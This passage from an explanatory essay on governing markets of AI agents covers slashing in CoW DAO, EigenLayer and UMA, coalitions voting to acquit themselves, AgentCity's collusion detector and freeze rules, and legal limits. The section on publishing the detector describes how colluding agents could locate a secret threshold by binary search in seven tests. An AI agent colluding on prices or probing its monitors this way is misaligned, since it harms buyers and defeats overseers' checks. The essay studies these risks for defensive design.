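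The accounts were linked, but that did not show whose money they held. Voters also had a stake in the result, because taking CCN's tokens would increase every other holder's share of the vote. A fair procedure would have settled what CCN was accused of before the vote and let it respond. By the end of the case, the tokens were worth only $35 million, which is a good reason to hold bonds in something more stable than the market's own token.

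### A ban first and a vote afterwards

CoW Protocol is a trading service in which programs called solvers compete to execute users' orders. Its token holders make decisions by vote through CoW DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation. MEV Blocker's *Solver competition rules* describes three levels of enforcement. The smart contract blocks trades that violate a user's price limit. Software outside the blockchain ranks the solvers' bids and penalises missed deadlines. The DAO handles conduct that neither the contract nor the software can reliably stop, such as faking trades to improve a score or shifting gains from one user to another. *CIP-11* proposed this enforcement by the DAO, with published rules, checks after the trade and slashing by vote.

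One rule requires solvers to give users at least the price available through a listed set of exchanges and tokens. CoW DAO's *EBBO violations* sets out the procedure:

1. Someone reports a violation within three months, and the core team calculates the user's loss against a reference trade.
2. The solver has 72 hours to repay the user. It can also propose another moment for the comparison, but only once.
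3. If the solver doesn't repay, the team bars it from trading and opens the case to public comment for 72 hours.
4. Token holders vote. If they approve the penalty, the bond pays the refund. If they reject it, the solver returns.

A seller that earns $10 a day would lose about $30 to a wrongful ban before voting began, far less than a wrongful $625 fine. But the core team chooses whom to ban, so a coalition that gained control of the team could do considerable damage without winning a vote.

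CoW also has a benchmark that the shipping-data market lacks, because other exchanges publish prices for the same tokens at the same moment. But the benchmark did not settle one case in 2025. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* describes a user who received 29.6442 units of a token that tracks bitcoin. The official reference route would have given only 25.97, so the solver had easily met the minimum. The core team instead used a more complicated route that would have given about 29.67, found the user about 0.026 short, and invoked the vaguer rule against shifting gains.

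The formal test for that rule was not well defined in every case, so CoW could not fully automate it. The team also admitted that it had not investigated its alerts in time. The solver had already repaid several other users. CoW's developers preferred to remove the opportunity. Goverland, a site that lists governance votes, shows a proposal to replace the auction with a design intended to treat traders more fairly.

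CoW's slashing votes have covered accidents as well as rule-breaking. *CIP-22* (Anna, 2023) proposed slashing the bond behind Barter, a hacked solver, after CoW lost $166,183. Another solver, GlueX, exposed $76,783 of CoW's money to theft in November 2024 through faulty code. The team barred GlueX, which repaid everything the next day and later returned. *CIP-55* (Chris and Angelidakis, 2024) reported no malicious intent, so the vote was a formality to move money GlueX had already repaid. Both votes passed, but neither case shows how token holders would judge an accusation of collusion.

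### Random juries and veto committees

A random jury is harder to bribe in advance because nobody knows who will serve. EO notes that jurors can come from outside the protocol's own validators, which would keep a coalition of validators from judging itself. Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, draws jurors in proportion to the tokens they have staked and pays those who vote with the majority. The losing side can pay for an appeal to a larger jury. In 2021, a court in the Mexican state of Jalisco enforced an arbitrator's award that followed a vote by three Kleros jurors in a rent dispute.

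If the market drew jurors from its own agents, an owner of 300 accounts would hold a majority on about one in 40 juries of 21, the same rate as for panels of reporters. On appeal to a jury of 101, the owner's chance of a majority would fall to less than one in 100,000. Larger juries help less if the jurors run on the same language model and misread evidence in the same way. Paying jurors to agree with each other encourages them to guess the popular answer.

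A veto committee reviews penalties that others propose. EigenLayer once planned a single committee for all the services that use its stake. Originally, any service could slash an operator's entire stake, so one bad decision could hurt many other services. *There is no global veto committee on EigenLayer* explains that the designers dropped the committee because operators can now reserve separate stake for each service.

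EigenCloud's *Design Slashing* says that a service may slash for any reason, without proof on the blockchain, and advises services to add their own delays and veto committees. Such a committee has to work quickly. Stake remains slashable for about 14 days after its owner asks to withdraw it, according to EigenCloud's *Safety Delays*, so a three-week review could come too late.

Some services can also keep the money they slash. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* acknowledges that this gives them an incentive to slash, and warns that services and operators could collude against the people who supplied the stake. In the post *EigenYields Yield AVS slashed ~250M on March 29, 2026*, a user reports losing about $3,570 when a service sent slashed stake to its own vaults. The total of about 250 million in the title is the user's own figure. *Delegator Shield*, Chainza's funding request for an alert service,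 reports that the user noticed 35 days later.

EigenCloud's 2025 documentation for EigenLayer described an escrow from which governance could return slashed funds. By 2026, however, a service could slash stake and move the money out immediately. *[DRAFT] ELIP-016* proposed a seven-day delay and an emergency power to stop the transfer. mcurtis announced its approval in June 2026 in *Protocol Council Evaluation*. In the discussion, one participant objected that nobody would tell the stake's owners that the seven days had begun. The user who noticed after 35 days would have been four weeks too late. A longer delay would help, and Polkadot's designers chose about four weeks in which governance could cancel a mistaken slash. But a direct notice would help owners who don't watch the blockchain more than a few extra days would.

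### What a split can settle

Users can overrule every other decider by splitting the blockchain. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ETH from an investment fund called The DAO. About a month later, most Ethereum users switched to a version that returned the money. A minority kept the original chain, now called Ethereum Classic. To defeat a penalty imposed this way, a coalition has to persuade most users and exchanges to stay on the original chain, which is much harder than buying a majority of votes.

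A split copies a chain's own tokens but not assets held elsewhere. After Terra's stablecoin collapsed, one proposal was to split the blockchain and leave the stablecoin out of the new chain (Fortune, 2022). If the shipping-data market held its bonds in USDC, the issuer would not redeem the same bond for dollars on both copies, so it could effectively choose which copy prevailed. A split is also too disruptive for a dispute over what 40 sellers charged at one port.

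### A coalition that judges itself

A coalition with enough stake to profit from an attack may also have enough votes to acquit itself. Suppose the market's 1,000 agents decide cases by vote, with one vote for each $10,000 bond. Every coalition member votes to acquit, and every honest agent either votes to convict or abstains.

| Accounts the coalition needs | Every agent votes | 40% of honest agents vote |
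|---|---|---|
| To acquit itself, if a majority convicts | 500 | 286 |
| To convict a rival, if a majority convicts | 501 | 286 |
| To acquit itself, if two-thirds convict | 334 | 167 |
| To convict a rival, if two-thirds convict | 667 | 445 |

Requiring two-thirds of the votes to punish a seller protects honest sellers from a hostile majority, but it lets a coalition with more than a third of the votes escape punishment. At 40 per cent turnout, 167 accounts would be enough to block a penalty. Their bonds would total $1.67 million, which would cost the owner about $83,500 a year in interest. A single false freight rate could be worth far more if it triggered $2 million in insurance payments.

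The market should bar accused agents from voting only on their own cases, and require a deposit for each agent accused. If it barred them from all votes, an owner of 300 out of 1,000 accounts could accuse 401 honest rivals at once. That would leave 599 voters, and the owner would control 300 of them, a bare majority.

Buyers who expect refunds and sellers who compete with the accused have conflicts of interest too. Reviewers with no stake in the market would avoid these conflicts, but someone has to appoint and pay them. That expense seems unavoidable in pricing cases.

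### Who can change the rules, and with what notice?

A coalition that can't win a case may be able to change the rules. After the disputed Polymarket results, Poettcker (2025), in *UMIP-189*, proposed a contract that lets Polymarket set the bond, the challenge period and the list of accounts allowed to propose results. The proposal passed on 6 August, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA's token holders still decide disputes, and anyone can still start one.

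Polymarket and Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, can upgrade this contract if both sign. Poettcker's proposal mentions no waiting period for such upgrades. OpenZeppelin (2025), which audited the code, assumed that the administrators would act in users' interest, which an audit cannot confirm.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month under the new contract. UMA compared that month with the one before, so a change in the mix of bets could explain part of the fall. The figures also don't show whether token holders decided the remaining disputes any better.

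EigenLayer requires 17.5 days' notice before a service changes which contract can slash. matt.nelson (2026), writing for EigenLayer's Protocol Council, reports that one reviewer found a way around this. If the slashing contract is upgradeable, the service can replace its code without notice while keeping the same address. Another reviewer warned that a delay does little for users who can't understand what changed.

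Notice of a rule change also helps only agents that can leave in time. In a market that holds bonds for seven weeks, a seller given 17.5 days' notice would still have its bond locked when the new rule took effect. The market should therefore apply new rules only to quotes posted after the change. A seller that objected could then stop quoting and wait for its bond to be released under the old rules.

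Emergencies need a faster procedure. EigenLayer's council noted that the group that can pause the system has a lot of power. In the shipping-data market, such a group should be able to stop a penalty but never impose one. A coalition could still use a pause to delay its case until it could withdraw its bonds, so any pause should also freeze withdrawals by the accused.

### Should agents be able to read the detector?

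If the detector is published, honest sellers can check their own prices before quoting them, accused sellers can rerun the test, and outsiders can see whether the operator exempts its friends from penalties. Without the code, a penalised seller could not tell a correct result from a software error.

But agents can learn from a published rule exactly how much misconduct it allows. UMA's list of approved proposers requires at least five proposals in six months and 95 per cent accuracy. An account with 19 correct proposals can therefore submit one false one and stay on the list, although it may lose that proposal's bond. In CoW's 2025 case, the solver beat the published minimum price and still shifted gains away from the user.

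Keeping the detection threshold secret offers only temporary protection. Suppose the detector flags groups whose prices have a correlation above a secret threshold between 0.70 and 0.80. A coalition could set the price correlation among a group of its own accounts to 0.75, see whether the detector flagged the group, and then test the midpoint of the remaining range. Seven tests would locate the threshold to within 0.001. An insider could also sell the threshold, and honest sellers could not tell if the operator had lowered it for a rival.

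Changing the threshold at random makes testing less useful. If the market drew a new value from that range each month, a coalition at 0.79 would have a 90 per cent chance of being flagged. But the detector would also flag honest sellers at 0.75 in half of all months, while a fixed threshold of 0.80 would never flag them.

The operator could also commit to a secret threshold by posting its cryptographic hash at the start of the month and revealing the threshold at the end. Anyone could then confirm that the operator had not changed it after seeing the prices. EO likewise suggests surprise inspections, which can use published tests as long as the timing is secret.

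It seems reasonable to keep the criteria for choosing whom to investigate secret, because a mistake at that stage does a seller little harm. The test for taking a seller's collateral should be public, even if some coalitions learn to stay below its threshold.

### AgentCity's separation of powers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing the power to make rules and settle disputes between agents and humans. Agents vote on the rules for each task, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. Only humans can change the minimum stakes, the reputation formula or the threshold at which software freezes an agent. Every agent must have a registered human owner, who bears the financial penalty if the agent breaks the rules.

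The vote also serves as a collusion detector. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the software compares the rankings of every pair of agents. One measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of proposals in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. If a flagged group has enough votes to affect the result, the system delays the proposal for review.

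This test, like others, can flag agents who honestly agree. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 orders, and 200 agents form 19,900 pairs. If every agent ranked the proposals at random, about 166 pairs would match exactly. Agents with similar interests would match far more often. The designers plan a preliminary poll to show whether agents agreed before they discussed the proposals, but members of a coalition could arrange their votes before that poll.

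A panel of at least five human judges handles disputes. Judges can't have ties to an agent in the case, and none can be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row. Each judge posts a share of the value at stake, V. With n judges, Ruan and Zhang put the minimum cost of bribing the panel at

⌈2n/3⌉ × V/n

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This comes to 80 per cent of V for five judges and 71 per cent for seven. They call bribery economically irrational at these prices, but a briber who could take all of V would still make a profit. Judges might also accept less than their full stake if they doubted that anyone would catch them.

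The system's finances create another conflict of interest. Confiscated stakes go into a common fund that helps pay for governance, so the fund's managers have a reason to favour penalties when it is short of money. Under the default settings, the fund would receive $51,000 a month and spend $98,700, though Ruan and Zhang say that adjusting the settings would close the gap.

Ruan and Zhang propose an experiment to test the design. It would run 200 simulated agents for 200 rounds, ten times under each of four sets of rules, and a second experiment would use up to 1,000 agents. Halfway through, five agents would form a voting bloc and submit identical rankings. The researchers predict that the detector will find at least 80 per cent of such blocs within two rounds of voting. Their plan did not yet specify a language model, so they had no results to report. They acknowledge that identical rankings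 are the easiest form of coordination to detect. The simulated judges would follow fixed rules, so the experiment would not show how people decide difficult cases.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a companion working paper that has not been peer reviewed, extends the same division to an entire economy of agents. Agents would run in secure hardware, serious disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", and more than 60 specialised institutions would share oversight. Ruan illustrates the system with a hypothetical cross-border settlement between financial institutions, and acknowledges that the system still needs a theory of when participants would accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate.

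### How often would a freeze stop a normal agent?

AgentCity also freezes an agent whose behaviour differs too much from its own past. Suppose the threshold is two standard deviations above the agent's average distance from its baseline. If those distances are normally distributed, an agent behaving as usual would exceed the threshold in about 2.3 per cent of checks.

With one independent check an hour, each agent would have a 42 per cent chance of at least one freeze a day. A market of 1,000 agents would produce about 550 freezes a day. Reviewing a day's freezes at five minutes each would take about 45 hours. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce the number to about 32 a day, but there would be more if extreme behaviour were more common than in a normal distribution.

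AgentCity uses two scorers to reduce errors. If both had to agree and their errors were independent, a threshold of two standard deviations would cause only about 12 freezes a day. But both would score the same behaviour, so their errors would probably overlap.

Comparing agents with their past behaviour is also better at detecting hacked agents than cartels. If 40 sellers have always charged 8 cents, that price is part of their baseline and won't trigger an alert. A Rotterdam seller that raises its price because satellite images cost more would look unusual. A freeze may help stop a compromised agent before it spends more money, but it should expire quickly and never count as evidence of collusion.

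### Appeals and compensation

An appeal should go to an outside panel, not back to whoever decided the case, and the contract should hold the penalty until the panel rules. The market could notify both the agent and its owner, since an agent may fail to recognise a legal notice or may have stopped running.

Refunding every mistaken fine would cost nearly $320,000 a year with the sensitive detector and about $64,000 with the cautious one. Setting this money aside would give the operator a reason to choose the more accurate detector, if the operator had to cover any shortfall.

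A seller could also go to court, although it might struggle to identify whom to sue. In a 2024 case against Lido DAO, a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the DAO was a partnership and some large investors were its partners. The ruling was preliminary and concerned token sales, but it suggests that people who help govern a protocol can't assume its code shields them from liability for a wrongful penalty.

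The size of the penalty may also matter. English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest, a test the UK Supreme Court set in 2015. A market that took $10,000 from a seller for overcharging buyers by $1,008 would have to justify the difference, for example by showing how rarely it detects collusion. Because the smart contract collects the penalty before any court hears the case, the seller would have to sue to recover the money.

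### Punishing prices that the law may allow

Competition law often permits the behaviour that a pricing detector would flag. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises* (1954) that parallel conduct alone does not prove one, and in *Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit must allege more than parallel conduct. The European Union's Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", which can fall short of an agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices do not prove such a practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation.

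The three Singapore sellers that raised their prices from 5 to 8 cents could therefore be acting lawfully if each simply expected the others to follow. California has made some cases involving shared pricing software easier to bring. Since January 2026, state law has specifically prohibited using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. Sellers that use the same software still don't break this law merely by charging the same price.

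A private market can set stricter rules than the law, and sellers that dislike them can go elsewhere. Stricter rules can be reasonable when public quotes make tacit collusion unusually easy. But a market that bans sellers from following competitors' prices has to specify what they should charge instead, and it can't do that soundly without knowing their costs. Until it can, sealing quotes or helping new sellers enter would be fairer than confiscating sellers' bonds just because their prices are parallel.

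Letting token holders vote on which prices the detector accepts could create a legal problem. If the voters were competing sellers, they would be agreeing on prices through the protocol. Buyers or an independent body should make those decisions instead.
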